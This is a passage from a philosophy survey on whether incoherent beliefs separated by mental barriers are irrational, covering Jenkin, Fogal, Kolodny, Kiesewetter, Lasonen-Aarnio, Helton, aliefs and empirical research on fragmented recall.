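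This example is less convincing than Lewis's, because the amateur could also have found the move by going through the rules deliberately, and not doing so may be ordinary carelessness. Suppose the amateur does go through them and concludes that castling is possible, but still briefly believes at each glance that it is not. That belief is much more like the belief that the stick is bent, and is no longer obviously irrational.

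### The two employees

The stick example is Jenkin's first objection to Austerity, which would count the viewer's automatic belief as fully irrational. The second objection compares two employees who have had good reviews, compliments and pay rises. Employee A believes that the job is going well but feels anxious and inadequate. Employee B feels confident and relaxed but persistently believes that dismissal could come at any moment. Both seem somewhat irrational, but B seems more so. Jenkin attributes this difference to emotion being more encapsulated than belief.

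Jenkin considers two other explanations. The first is that praise gives people reasons for beliefs but not for feelings. But it is natural to say that someone who has been praised has good reason to feel confident, and B's feelings do respond to the praise, as A's could over time. The second explanation appeals to incoherence. If beliefs and feelings have to cohere with each other, both employees fail equally. If only beliefs have to cohere, A's anxiety is not at fault, although it seems to be.

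Another weakness of the comparison is that beliefs and emotions differ in more than encapsulation. B's belief is false and could lead B to turn down a mortgage or look for another job. People may judge it more harshly for those reasons, regardless of encapsulation.

### Measuring the reduction

Jenkin's view gives these results:

| Case | Encapsulation | Irrationality |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's beliefs about Princeton | Weak | High |
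| Employee A's anxiety | Moderate | Moderate |
| The amateur's belief that castling is impossible | Moderate over a long period | Moderate |
| The belief that the stick is bent | Strong while looking | Very low |
| A belief from a perfectly sealed system | Complete | None |

Jenkin calls irrationality "inversely proportional" to encapsulation, but this can't be meant literally. Dividing by the degree of encapsulation would never give zero, which is the result Jenkin wants for a perfectly sealed system. A better formula uses *f* for how irrational the failure would be without a barrier, and *e* for encapsulation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

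irrationality = *f* × (1 − *e*)

For illustration, if *f* is 0.8, a weak barrier of 0.25 reduces the irrationality to 0.6, and a strong one of 0.9 reduces it to 0.08. Encapsulation depends on which information a system can use, how often, how quickly, in what circumstances and with how much effort. Jenkin adds these factors together without giving them a common unit, so it is unclear how to compare a system that receives information rarely but quickly with one that receives it often but slowly. If Norby is right that recall depends on passing cues, Lewis's beliefs may even have been more isolated on some days than on others.

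The reduction applies only when a barrier causes the failure. Someone who has the relevant evidence in the same fragment but is too lazy to consider it gets no reduction.

Other limits excuse a belief completely. Jenkin says that a belief need not respond to a reason too complicated for any human mind to grasp, or to one that the agent misses while attending wholly to something more important. This would excuse the mathematician, and perhaps the person reading the lease in Lee's Neighbor case. But on Jenkin's account these limits are architectural too, so we need an explanation of why they excuse a belief entirely when most barriers only reduce its irrationality. For the mathematician, the answer may be that the limit is practically absolute. Attention comes in degrees, though, so it would be more consistent to say that the person reading the lease is slightly irrational.

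### Slow responses

Jenkin sets no strict time limit for responding to reasons. If Employee A's anxiety fades after months of reassurance or therapy, it has responded to the praise and is rational in the end. A slower response is often a poorer one, but slowness already counts toward how encapsulated a system is. Jenkin therefore does not need the deadline that causes trouble for the remediability view.

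The period one considers matters, because vision is strongly encapsulated at any given moment but only moderately so over years of learning. Jenkin applies the momentary standard to the stick and the long-term one to the amateur. If the standards were swapped, the viewer of the stick would be moderately irrational and the amateur hardly irrational.

One could defend Jenkin's choice by pointing out that practice usually teaches players to see available moves but does not seem to make sticks in water look straight. But this defence depends on whether learning could correct the particular mistake, not on how encapsulated vision is in general. Jenkin's view would then be close to a version of the remediability view that comes in degrees and counts correction by learning as well as by reasoning.

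### Encapsulation and control

The view is about encapsulation, which Jenkin argues is distinct from a lack of control, even though people usually have less control over the more encapsulated parts of their minds. Vision is strongly encapsulated, but people can immediately change what they see by closing their eyes. They can also distract themselves from anxiety by watching cat videos. In both cases, they control the result by changing the system's input.

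A narrower proposal is that irrationality depends on whether a person can control which information a system uses when its input stays the same. Jenkin replies that people often lack this control even where there is no barrier. For example, stereotypes can affect ordinary inferences despite a person's efforts to keep them out. Such inferences still seem irrational, and Jenkin's view explains this more easily than a view based on immediate control.

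The reply is weaker against a view based on long-term control. People can often reduce the influence of a stereotype by practice, just as they can train their vision or calm their anxiety. Jenkin relies on such indirect change to answer the complaint that the view demands too much. If a person can train a system to respond to reasons, the criteria of encapsulation and long-term control will often give the same results.

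### From reasons to coherence

Jenkin's view covers many contradictions. Anyone who believes both p and not-p has at least one belief that fails to respond to their evidence, and on this view the belief is less irrational when a barrier causes the failure. The view does not cover credences that the evidence permits separately but that are incoherent together. In a footnote, Jenkin is open to a coherence requirement that applies with less force to encapsulated systems, but does not develop one.

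Fogal's *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure* provides a way to do so. Fogal doubts that strict requirements explain structural irrationality. Suppose you believe p, and that if p then q, but also believe that someone has given you a drug that badly impairs your reasoning. It is not clear that you go wrong by failing to conclude q. On Fogal's account, your first two beliefs put pressure on you to believe q, and your belief about the drug counteracts it. Like a physical force, such pressure has a strength and a direction. What is structurally rational depends on how all the pressures balance.

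A belief can oppose the pressure to believe something or undermine that pressure. If a juror thinks there is strong evidence of guilt, that creates some pressure to believe the defendant is guilty, but a belief that the police are corrupt creates pressure the other way. Coming to think that a friend is a habitual liar undermines the pressure to believe what the friend tells you. If you believe both p and not-p, each belief puts pressure on you to revise the other, and usually only giving one of them up relieves it.

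Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, extend this into an account on which a set of attitudes is incoherent to the extent that its members oppose each other. For example, someone who believes p, and that if p then q, makes a worse mistake if they are certain that q is false than if they are fairly confident that it is. Fogal and Risberg leave open whether numbers can represent these opposing pressures and how to add them up.

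On this account, the strength of the pressure does not depend on isolation. We estimate it by asking how strongly the first belief would count for or against the second if the first were fully justified and everything else stayed the same. But Fogal allows in a footnote that whether and how pressure arises may depend on an agent's cognitive capacities. There are two ways to add isolation to the model.

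One explanation is that barriers weaken the pressure between beliefs. A complete barrier would then remove it, and the agent with two stores would not be incoherent at all. Fogal and Risberg call a set of attitudes neutral if none of them supports or opposes any other, as with the beliefs that it is raining and that Washington is the US capital. It is hard to accept that beliefs in p and not-p could be neutral in this sense.

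The other is to say that the pressure stays the same, but an agent is less irrational for not responding to it if a barrier is in the way. Incoherence would then depend only on the beliefs, while irrationality would also depend on the barrier. *When Things Fail to Fit Together* provides a partial precedent. Fogal describes Todd, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly but has never considered whether he can fly. There is pressure on Todd to believe that he can, but Fogal does not think Todd is irrational for not having drawn the conclusion yet. The precedent is only partial because Todd is missing a belief, whereas the agent with two stores has two conflicting beliefs.

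The model also helps with the stick that looks bent in water. No barrier stops the viewer's belief that the stick is bent from putting pressure on their belief that it is straight. As in Setiya's argument, this pressure would count in favour of giving up the wrong belief. But the viewer also believes that water makes straight sticks look bent, which undermines the pressure, just as thinking that a friend is a liar undermines the pressure to believe them. An observer needs to know only the viewer's other beliefs to get this result, whereas the amended remediability principle also required knowing which belief the evidence supported.

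### Less irrational or less to blame?

Jenkin argues for Architectural Sensitivity as the best explanation of how people judge the cases, and accepts that those judgements may not match what rationality requires. A defender of Austerity can explain the judgements differently, by suggesting that every failure to respond to the same reason is equally irrational but people blame an agent less when a barrier causes the failure. Jenkin describes human limitations as both rational flaws and "individually absolving", and absolving people normally means clearing them of blame.

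An example can help separate the two explanations. Two employees both believe that they are about to lose their jobs, despite having the same evidence that their jobs are safe. The first could correct the belief with a minute's thought, while the second would need months of therapy. The first may seem more irrational because they have not bothered to think. But if the evidence has only just arrived and neither has had a free minute, a difference in blame could not explain any remaining difference between them, and it is doubtful that any difference remains.

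Jenkin could reply that the view evaluates beliefs rather than people, and that nobody blames a belief. Suppose Fabian turns up his stereo so often that he eventually cannot think about the evidence against his charm. On Jenkin's view, his flattering belief becomes less irrational as this barrier hardens. Many people would be reluctant to say so, because Fabian built the barrier himself. Jenkin can answer that Fabian is still to blame for building it, even though his belief is now less irrational. But if how much a person is to blame need not match how irrational the belief is, a defender of Austerity can also say that the belief that the stick is bent is fully irrational and the viewer is not to blame for it.

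### A perfectly sealed system

Isolation generally only reduces irrationality, but Jenkin holds that the failures of a perfectly isolated system are not irrational at all. Jenkin thinks such systems are rare, if they exist, and that the best candidates are the earliest stages of sensory processing. On this view, almost every failure of an isolated system in people is therefore irrational to some degree.

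The agent with two stores is designed to be an exception. Neither of its beliefs is irrational for ignoring the evidence in the other store, as Lenience also implies. If the agent could leave notes for itself, the stores would not be completely isolated, and its beliefs would be very slightly irrational.

The agent has the evidence in both stores, since it can act on each. It therefore violates the requirement to respond to all its relevant reasons, yet it is not irrational to any degree, which is odd. Jenkin mentions another formulation of the view, in which encapsulation weakens the requirement itself. This avoids the oddity, but a requirement weakened until it has no force is hard to distinguish from one that does not apply.

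Jenkin's gradual approach has an advantage over the remediability view if the injury dividing Lewis's beliefs develops slowly. On Jenkin's view, Lewis's irrationality declines as the routes between the beliefs become slower and harder to use, whereas the remediability view excuses him only when the last route closes. Defenders of the whole-agent requirement will object that Lewis ends up with no irrationality even though his beliefs still contradict each other. But if barriers leave the pressure between beliefs unchanged, one can agree that he is as incoherent as ever and still deny that he is irrational.

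## The view that incoherence is not a fault in itself

If Lewis can stay as incoherent as ever while ceasing to be irrational, perhaps his incoherence never made him irrational. Several philosophers hold that rationality doesn't require coherence. On their view, when incoherent beliefs are irrational, the irrationality comes from some other fault, such as ignoring evidence. A barrier between two beliefs then matters to their rationality only if it affects that other fault.

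### Coherence as a by-product

In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny calls it a myth that we must be formally coherent "as such". He thinks there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes. People who follow the evidence on each question will generally have coherent beliefs without trying to, and it is easy to mistake this by-product for a requirement of rationality.

The argument relies on the claim, which Daoust (2020) also discusses, that nobody ever has sufficient reason both to believe p and to disbelieve it. A simple model shows why. Suppose that evidence E is sufficient for a belief if it makes the belief at least 90 per cent probable. For any p,

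P(p | E) + P(not-p | E) = 1

so p and not-p cannot both reach 90 per cent. Someone who believes only what E sufficiently supports will never believe both.

In this model, following the evidence is less reliable at producing coherence in larger sets of beliefs. At least one of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton must be false, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. The evidence could therefore make all three two-thirds probable at most. If belief requires a probability of 90 per cent, at least one of the three lacks support, but if 65 per cent is enough, the evidence could permit all three. In general, n beliefs that cannot all be true can each have a probability of (n − 1)/n. For the author with 300 claims and a preface admitting an error, that is 300/301, more than 99 per cent. Kolodny's argument therefore works best for plain contradictions.

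Kolodny's argument assumes that a person's evidence can always be compared, which Johnston questions. A smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit has a record of failure but has also made a decision. If the record and the decision can't be weighed on a common scale, the smoker's evidence may not determine a single probability.

Kolodny's view fits the way people usually correct themselves. Someone who notices they have contradictory beliefs about the library's opening hours will look up the hours. Tossing a coin to decide which belief to drop would make them just as coherent, but it wouldn't show them which belief was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolodny thinks pursuing coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic.

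Kolodny still has to explain why a contradiction seems worse than an ordinary mistake. In 2007 he suggested that people who believe both p and not-p are always in a position to know that they have at least one belief without sufficient reason, while people who are coherent but mistaken may have no way to tell. Lewis was in a position to know this, and the viewer of the stick already knows which belief is at fault. But the agent with two stores can't discover from either store that the other contains the opposite belief. By Kolodny's test, that agent is more like someone who has made an ordinary mistake. So is the mathematician, who knows what they believe but not that the beliefs conflict.

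### Guaranteed failure to follow one's reasons

Kiesewetter's version, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), uses evidence-relative reasons, the reasons that a person's evidence gives them. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, illustrate these with two versions of a case from Bernard Williams. In one, a barman serves you petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, you are in a car mechanic's garage and find a glass of liquid that looks and smells like petrol, but you believe it is gin and tonic. In both cases, the fact that the liquid is petrol counts against drinking it, but only in the second do you have evidence that it is petrol, and only there would it be irrational to drink.

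Kiesewetter argues that a person's evidence-relative reasons can never sufficiently support every attitude in an incoherent set, so incoherence guarantees that at least one attitude lacks support. Fullhart and Martinez also define incoherence by a guaranteed failure, but for them the failure is that the beliefs cannot all be true. A mental barrier might change which reasons a person has, but it cannot change whether the beliefs can all be true.

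On Kiesewetter's account, a viewer who knows about refraction has evidence that supports believing the stick is straight. If looking at it also makes them believe that it is bent, only that belief is at fault. Setiya's argument seemed to imply that the viewer has a reason to give up the true belief, because they can't become coherent any other way. The argument doesn't apply to Kiesewetter's account, which doesn't assume that there is any reason to be coherent.

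Fogal and Worsnip object that the account gets the number of faults wrong. Their character Tom, like Ali earlier, believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot. Tom ignores his evidence in holding the first belief. Holding the third seems to be a second fault, but that belief is well supported on its own, so holding it can't be a further failure to follow the evidence. Tom's brother believes that he himself is Superman and can fly. He has more unsupported beliefs than Tom but is more coherent, and he seems, in a sense, more rational.

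A defender can reply that having beliefs that are guaranteed to include an unsupported one is worse than having beliefs that merely happen to include one. Tom's beliefs have this extra fault, unlike his brother's. Fogal and Worsnip point out that a defender who gives this reply accepts that structural irrationality is a distinct kind of irrationality, while still explaining it in terms of reasons.

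### What evidence a divided agent has

Suppose that one store contains evidence that makes p 90 per cent probable, and the other contains independent evidence that makes not-p 90 per cent probable. Suppose also that p was as likely as not before any evidence came in. The first body of evidence multiplies the odds of p by nine and the second divides them by nine:

1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1

Taken together, the evidence again makes the odds on p even. If the agent has all of it, the agent has sufficient reason for neither belief and should suspend judgement about p. If each belief has to fit only the evidence in its own store, each is 90 per cent probable on that evidence, and the agent has done nothing wrong.

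The verdict therefore depends on what counts as having evidence. In Errol Lord's version of the account, people have a reason only if they are in a position to know it. The agent is in a position to know each piece of evidence when it uses the right store, but is never in a position to know all of it at once. Under Jenkin's looser condition, it has the evidence in both stores because it can act on each.

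The petrol example offers some support for a stricter condition. The person in the bar is not irrational, because nothing available to them shows that the drink is petrol. Similarly, an agent using one store cannot access the evidence in the other. Unlike the contents of the glass, however, that evidence is in the agent's mind. If the agent bets on p in the morning from one store and against p in the afternoon from the other, it is strange to say that in the afternoon it lacks the evidence it relied on that morning.

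The condition would also be too strict if it covered only the evidence a person is using at the moment. Egan's friend flipped the computer's switch in a power cut because the knowledge that computers need electricity wasn't active. If inactive knowledge didn't count, the friend would have had no reason to expect the computer to stay off. More plausibly, people have whatever evidence they could use to answer the question. That includes Lewis's memories of both the street and the railway, but not evidence that a permanent barrier keeps a person from using.

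Kiesewetter's account therefore doesn't settle the case of the two stores. If the agent has the evidence in both stores, it should suspend judgement even though it can never weigh the evidence together. This resembles the whole-agent requirement, but applies to evidence instead of coherence. If the agent has only the evidence in the store it is using, believing both p and not-p no longer guarantees a failure. Kiesewetter's claim would then hold only for beliefs that can draw on the same evidence, which would bring it close to the within-fragment or remediability view.

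The mathematician's case raises the same difficulty about logic. If evidence supports everything it entails, the evidence for the axioms counts decisively against the conjecture, and the mathematician believes something without sufficient reason. If evidence supports only what a person could work out from it, both the axioms and the conjecture may be well supported. In that case the guarantee fails again, even though no barrier separates the beliefs.

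### Credences that are permitted separately

The most common objection to Kiesewetter's account is that a person's reasons might permit each of several attitudes that are incoherent together. In the earlier example, someone has credences of 0.61 in p and 0.4 in not-p, and the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in p. The encyclopedia credits this example to Julia Staffel.

One reply is that evidence never permits more than one precise credence in a proposition. 0.6 and 0.61 cannot then both be right, so anyone who combines 0.61 with 0.4 has made at least one mistake. This restores the guarantee, but it is hard to believe that a witness's vague memory could settle a credence to two decimal places.

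Another reply is that vague evidence calls for a vague credence. The right attitude might be the range from 0.6 to 0.61 for p and the range from 0.39 to 0.4 for not-p. Someone who picks 0.61 for p and 0.4 for not-p is then too precise about both. This reply is more plausible for the witness, but it implies that people often make a mistake just by settling on a number.

Lord suggests instead that adopting one credence changes the reasons for others. Once you settle on 0.61 for p, you are no longer permitted to choose 0.4 for not-p. The idea comes from similar cases involving intentions. Suppose you are permitted either to stay at home or to go to the supermarket, which you can reach only by bike. If you decide to go, you may then have a new reason to get on the bike.

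An undivided person would rarely end up with credences of 0.61 and 0.4, because people usually work out one credence from the other. An agent with two stores could easily end up with them if both stores contained the same evidence and each settled one of the credences. On either of the first two replies, at least one credence would still fail to fit the evidence. Lord's reply works only if a choice made in one store can change the agent's reasons in the other, which again raises the question of possession.

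Fogal and Risberg object instead that accounts like Kiesewetter's count attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent. A random collection of unrelated beliefs would then be as coherent as a theory whose parts support each other.

### Incoherence and bad dispositions

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio avoids the need for a guarantee. She thinks typical incoherent people go wrong by showing bad dispositions that a person who is good at following reasons would not have.

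Her main comparison is with a test for lifeguards. You secretly put a candidate into a simulation so realistic that he thinks he is at a real pool. A simulated swimmer shows the classic signs of drowning, and the candidate does nothing. Nobody was in danger, so he had no real reason to jump in, but you would be right not to hire him. People cannot respond to real drownings while ignoring perfect imitations, so whatever made him stand still would also do so at a real pool.

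Beliefs are similar because, to the believer, believing something seems like having a genuine reason. If you know that it is raining, you have a conclusive and very obvious reason not to believe that it isn't. Someone who believes both p and not-p fails to respond to what seems to be such a reason. The reason isn't genuine if the belief behind it is false, as one of the two must be, but the same disposition would lead them to ignore genuine reasons too.

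Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't think that incoherence always shows a bad disposition. In one of her examples, Ace believes both p and not-p, but he is not in a position to know that he believes not-p, and his beliefs seem consistent however carefully he examines them. She denies that he is blatantly irrational. In another example, Al believes that the *New York Times* reported p and that there is no reason to distrust the report, but he still doesn't believe p after considering the question. Al breaks none of the usual coherence requirements, yet he seems irrational in much the same way as people who break them.

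Her account can explain what is wrong with Fabian. When he turns up the stereo, he shows a disposition to avoid unwelcome evidence, and that disposition would protect other flattering beliefs just as well. Lewis was disposed not to compare his stored beliefs until something brought them together. That is usually sensible, since nobody could compare all their beliefs, and he responded properly once he noticed the conflict. The viewer of the stick is disposed to believe that things are as they look. This works well almost everywhere, and people could not feasibly have vision that makes an exception for sticks in water. The mathematician overlooks a reason that is far from obvious.

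It is less clear whether the agent with two stores shows any bad disposition. On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, a belief shows some disposition of an agent's if it is attributable to them and didn't merely happen to them. Each of this agent's beliefs shows a good disposition to follow the evidence in that belief's store, but the division between the stores seems to be something the designer did to the agent. Similarly, a lifeguard who fails to notice a drowning swimmer hidden behind a wall hasn't shown that he is bad at spotting drowning swimmers.

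One could instead describe the agent as disposed to go on believing p no matter what evidence enters the other store. This disposition is bad because it leads to a mistake whenever the other store has better evidence. But Lasonen-Aarnio judges people by dispositions that are feasible for beings like us, and an agent with this design could not feasibly do better, though an engineer could build one that did. The comparison with the lifeguard seems better, because the agent would give up one of the beliefs if both were ever in the same store. It is good at responding to reasons but cannot use this ability across the barrier between the stores.

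### Testing the theories on ordinary judgements

Messerli and Reuter (2024), in *Rationality Meets Facts*, tried to test whether people's ordinary idea of rationality has more to do with reasons or with coherence. In one of their stories, a 70-year-old woman called Anne believes both that the current flu can harm her, because her doctor said so, and that it cannot, because her neighbour said so. She notices the contradiction and gives up one belief. Participants rated how rational this was from −3 to 3. Messerli and Reuter expected people who cared only about coherence to approve no matter which belief she dropped.

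The researchers combined the results with those from a similar story about astrology. The average rating was 2.06 when the character kept the belief with the better reasons and −1.73 when the character kept the other one. They had recruited 401 people but excluded 218 for wrong answers to questions that checked whether participants understood the story as intended.

One might object that Anne probably also believes that doctors know more about flu than neighbours do, so siding with the neighbour would leave her incoherent in another way. Messerli and Reuter tested this with a character who grew up in a village where everyone trusted astrology or, in another version, where everyone distrusted it. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, but the analysis seems to have included only 58 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

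In another experiment, 221 people read about someone with two contradictory beliefs, each based on an expert's evidence, and said whether it was more rational to give up one belief or keep both. Of those who thought one belief had better evidence, 20 per cent said it was more rational to keep both. Of those who thought the evidence was equal, 54 per cent said so, which was not significantly different from an even split.

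Messerli and Reuter take a reasons-based theory to predict that participants will choose keeping both beliefs when the evidence is equal. But Kolodny and Kiesewetter would say that equally strong evidence on both sides supports neither belief, and participants could not choose to suspend judgement. The flu and astrology results are stronger evidence against the view that rationality is only coherence. They do not count against Fogal and Worsnip, who think that people can be irrational by being incoherent or by ignoring their evidence. The character notices the contradiction in all of these stories, so the experiments did not test how people judge someone who could never notice it.

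## Whether states that reasoning cannot reach are beliefs, and how isolated they are in people

The positions so far assume that the states an agent cannot reconcile are beliefs. Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It* that some are not, because people believe something only if they can revise it when they have good evidence against it. Someone who seems to have two beliefs that no reasoning could reconcile may therefore have only one, along with something that merely resembles a belief. In that case, the person has no incoherent beliefs and so cannot be irrational for having them.

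### The argument from revision

Helton's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone believes p and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence that not-p, rationality requires them to revise the belief.
2. If rationality requires someone to revise a mental state, they can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So if someone believes p and has such evidence against it, they can revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills they already have.

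Revising a belief means becoming less confident of it, suspending judgement or giving it up. The ability to do this need not be voluntary, just as people can recognise a relative's voice without choosing to. Other requirements can also outweigh the rational one. A parent who sees footage of their child shoplifting may have a moral duty to believe the child's denial, even though believing it still conflicts with the rational requirement.

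In support of the second premise, Helton points out that someone who cannot read Mandarin is not required to correct a belief in light of a Mandarin text, while a fluent reader might be. One could say that the first person lacks the evidence, so Helton adds the example of someone in the middle of a long proof who has all the evidence they need but is working at the limit of their mental capacity. This person is not required to draw the conclusion either.

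Only missing mechanisms and skills excuse people from having to revise a belief. Suppose a juror dislikes a defendant so much that they dwell on the incriminating evidence and can't stop believing the defendant is guilty while the dislike lasts. Helton thinks the juror must still revise the belief, because a dislike is a mental state and not a missing skill.

The remediability view also relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it uses the principle to limit what rationality requires. Helton holds that the requirement covers every belief and concludes instead that a state the agent can't revise is not a belief. Broome, whose requirements are strict, would reject both conclusions.

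Helton's response to a parallel argument makes the first premise look less secure. Some psychological evidence suggests that people automatically believe whatever they consider. If so, and if rationality required people to form beliefs only on good evidence, the same reasoning would show that humans have few beliefs or none. Helton rejects that result and concludes that there is no such requirement. The requirement to revise beliefs avoids this problem because people seem able to revise most of their views, for example when prompted to consider contrary evidence. But if facts about human psychology can rule out a requirement on forming beliefs, it is unclear why they could not create a few exceptions to the requirement on revising them.

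### Which of the four cases the argument removes

The argument clearly excludes only the case of the stick in water. The viewer has excellent evidence that the stick is straight but, while looking, can't revise the state that represents it as bent, so that state is not a belief by Helton's test. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton easily pass the test, since he revised two of them once he compared all three.

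If the axioms counted as strong evidence against the conjecture, the mathematician's belief in it would fail the test, because no human could follow the proof. But the mathematician would drop the conjecture at once on meeting a counterexample, and it would be odd if an ordinary mathematical opinion turned out not to be a belief because of a proof that nobody knows. It is more natural to say that the mathematician doesn't yet have the evidence in the relevant sense, so the opinion still counts as a belief.

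The agent with two stores can revise each of its states in response to evidence in the same store, but not evidence in the other. If it can reach all its evidence from whichever store it is using, both states are beliefs, and they contradict each other. If it can't, the result depends on which store has stronger evidence. Suppose the store containing p has weak evidence for p, and the other has strong evidence for not-p. The agent can't revise the first state in response to that strong evidence, so the first state is not a belief. If the evidence were equally strong on both sides, both states would be beliefs. It is hard to accept that a state could stop being a belief because of a change in a store it has no contact with.

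Helton allows that people can have conflicting beliefs when something masks their ability to revise them. But the barrier doesn't count as a mask on Helton's view, which requires an ability to show itself in some range of situations where the person's psychology is much as it is now. Without the barrier, the agent's psychology would be very different.

The hardest case for Helton involves only one belief. Sheryl believes, on good evidence, that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. She reads on flyers and keeps hearing from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, but she still goes there to shop every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays.

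Helton defends this by arguing that a state can be sincerely asserted, guide action and support many inferences without being a belief. The teenage heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire* seems to sincerely think that her uncle is a vampire, and she acts and reasons accordingly. Helton takes this to be a far-reaching fantasy, which the girl maintains because she believes something worse, that her uncle is abusing her. Sheryl doesn't hold her view about the market because of any such belief. She uses it after the lesion just as she did before, so it is hard to say what kind of state it has become.

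### Subdoxastic states and aliefs

An isolated state that is not a belief might be what *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) calls a subdoxastic state, which helps to cause beliefs without being one itself. For example, English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but usually can't say which rule it breaks. If their minds store the rule, they do so in a subdoxastic state.

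Stich also describes an experiment in which Béla Julesz showed viewers two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. The patterns were identical except that Julesz had shifted a section of one of them sideways. Viewers saw that section floating in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could report only the depth.

According to Stich, beliefs differ from such states in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. But a state can have the first feature without the second. A later discussion, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of someone who is disposed to judge that a certain grammatical principle is true, and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken. Yet this person is not disposed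 to infer that Chomsky is mistaken.

The agent with two stores is in a similar position, but on a larger scale. It can report each of its contradictory states while using the store that holds it, and can reason from that state to anything else the store supports. The two states seem to be beliefs that are isolated from each other, unlike subdoxastic states such as hidden rules of grammar, which are isolated from a person's beliefs in general.

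Aliefs are a better fit for the stick. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) introduces the term for a state that links a representation, a feeling and a tendency to act. Something in the person's surroundings or own mind can trigger it. One example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe it is safe, or they would stay off it. But many feel dizzy and hold on to the sides, because the sight of the drop triggers fear and an urge to retreat.

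Forgetfulness does not explain these reactions. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend and began searching her bag for her wallet to put the cash in, while explaining to the friend that she had left the wallet at home. Doubt does not seem to explain them either. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people hesitated to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they knew it was fudge.

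If a viewer only alieves that the stick is bent, they do not have contradictory beliefs about it. Critics doubt that a new kind of state is needed. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that people who sincerely say one thing but regularly act as if another were true are in between believing and not believing what they say. *Alief or Belief?* defends a mixed approach, on which a phobia of heights may need a different analysis from mere hesitation on the glass.

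The mixed approach seems right about the stick. A brief twitch of the hand towards the wrong place is weak evidence of a belief. If the viewer also made plans that assumed the stick was bent, such as choosing a curved case for it, it would be much harder to say that they merely alieved that it was bent.

### Isolated states as beliefs

Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn hold that beliefs are stored mental representations, defined by how they function in the mind, and that a state need not respond well to evidence to be a belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, require that beliefs can be true or false, enter into inferences and result from perception, among other things. A state can do all this inside one fragment without any contact with the rest of the mind. Sheryl's view about the market would count as a belief, and so would both states of the agent with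 two stores.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum invite readers who want to reserve "belief" for more respectable states to read "information" instead. This substitution is reasonable in a theory of memory, but it would change the question about rationality. A library can contain two books that contradict each other without being irrational. A person is open to a charge of irrationality only if they take two contradictory claims to be true, and storing the claims may not be enough for that.

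In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini takes a position between these views, proposing that beliefs need only be minimally rational. When the mind detects that a belief is incoherent with others, there must be some pressure to restore coherence, and discomfort if this fails. Requiring beliefs to be mostly rational would exclude many states that we ordinarily call beliefs, because they resist evidence or have little effect on action. But if anything a person sincerely asserted counted as a belief, too many states would count, and it would be hard to tell beliefs from assumptions and fantasies.

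Bergamaschi Ganapini tests the proposal on a superstition described by Andrew Huddleston, that people who clink glasses without making eye contact will have seven years of bad sex. Huddleston knows that this is false but regards his attitude as a "naughty" belief. He seems untroubled by the conflict, so Bergamaschi Ganapini concludes that he doesn't have the belief. Lewis, by contrast, could not have comfortably kept his three beliefs about Princeton once he noticed that they conflicted.

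By this test, the viewer of the stick probably doesn't believe that it is bent, since they notice the conflict and feel no need to resolve it. The mathematician and the agent with two stores have never detected a conflict, so their states can be beliefs even though they feel no discomfort. Helton and Bergamaschi Ganapini therefore both exclude the stick case from the dispute, for different reasons. Neither gives a good reason to exclude the case of the two stores, so it remains an open question whether incoherence that reasoning can't reach is irrational.

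### Recall that depends on context

Whether any person resembles the agent with two stores is an empirical question. Bendaña and Mandelbaum have gathered many findings against the idea that people keep all their beliefs in a single connected web and update them together.

In one experiment, participants read thirteen messages about a fictional warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next message withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or gas when answering questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Yet more than 90 per cent recalled the correction when asked.

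Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the original message and the correction, and used one or the other depending on the question. This assumes that participants believed their own explanations. But someone who has to say why a fire produced toxic fumes might mention burning paint as a guess if they have no other explanation.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that reading a false statement made people more likely to rate it as true later, even if they could answer the corresponding question correctly. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, after a single repetition participants judged that around half of the statements they had known to be false were true.

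Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was greater after three weeks. People seem to have drawn on partly different information each time, because if they had used all their information for the first guess, the second should only have added noise.

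Learned associations can also survive in one setting after disappearing in another. If an animal learns in one place that a bell means food, and then hears the bell repeatedly in a second place without getting food, it stops responding there. But the response often returns when the animal goes back to the first place. In one study of rats, the response returned even after 160 trials meant to eliminate it. These results bear less directly on belief, because a conditioned response may not involve one.

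None of these barriers is total. Participants recalled the correction about the fire when asked directly, and a change of place or the passage of time can bring different information to mind. Norby's explanation, that recall depends on temporary cues, would fit most of these results without assuming fixed fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves suspect that the mind is somewhere between completely fragmented and a single web.

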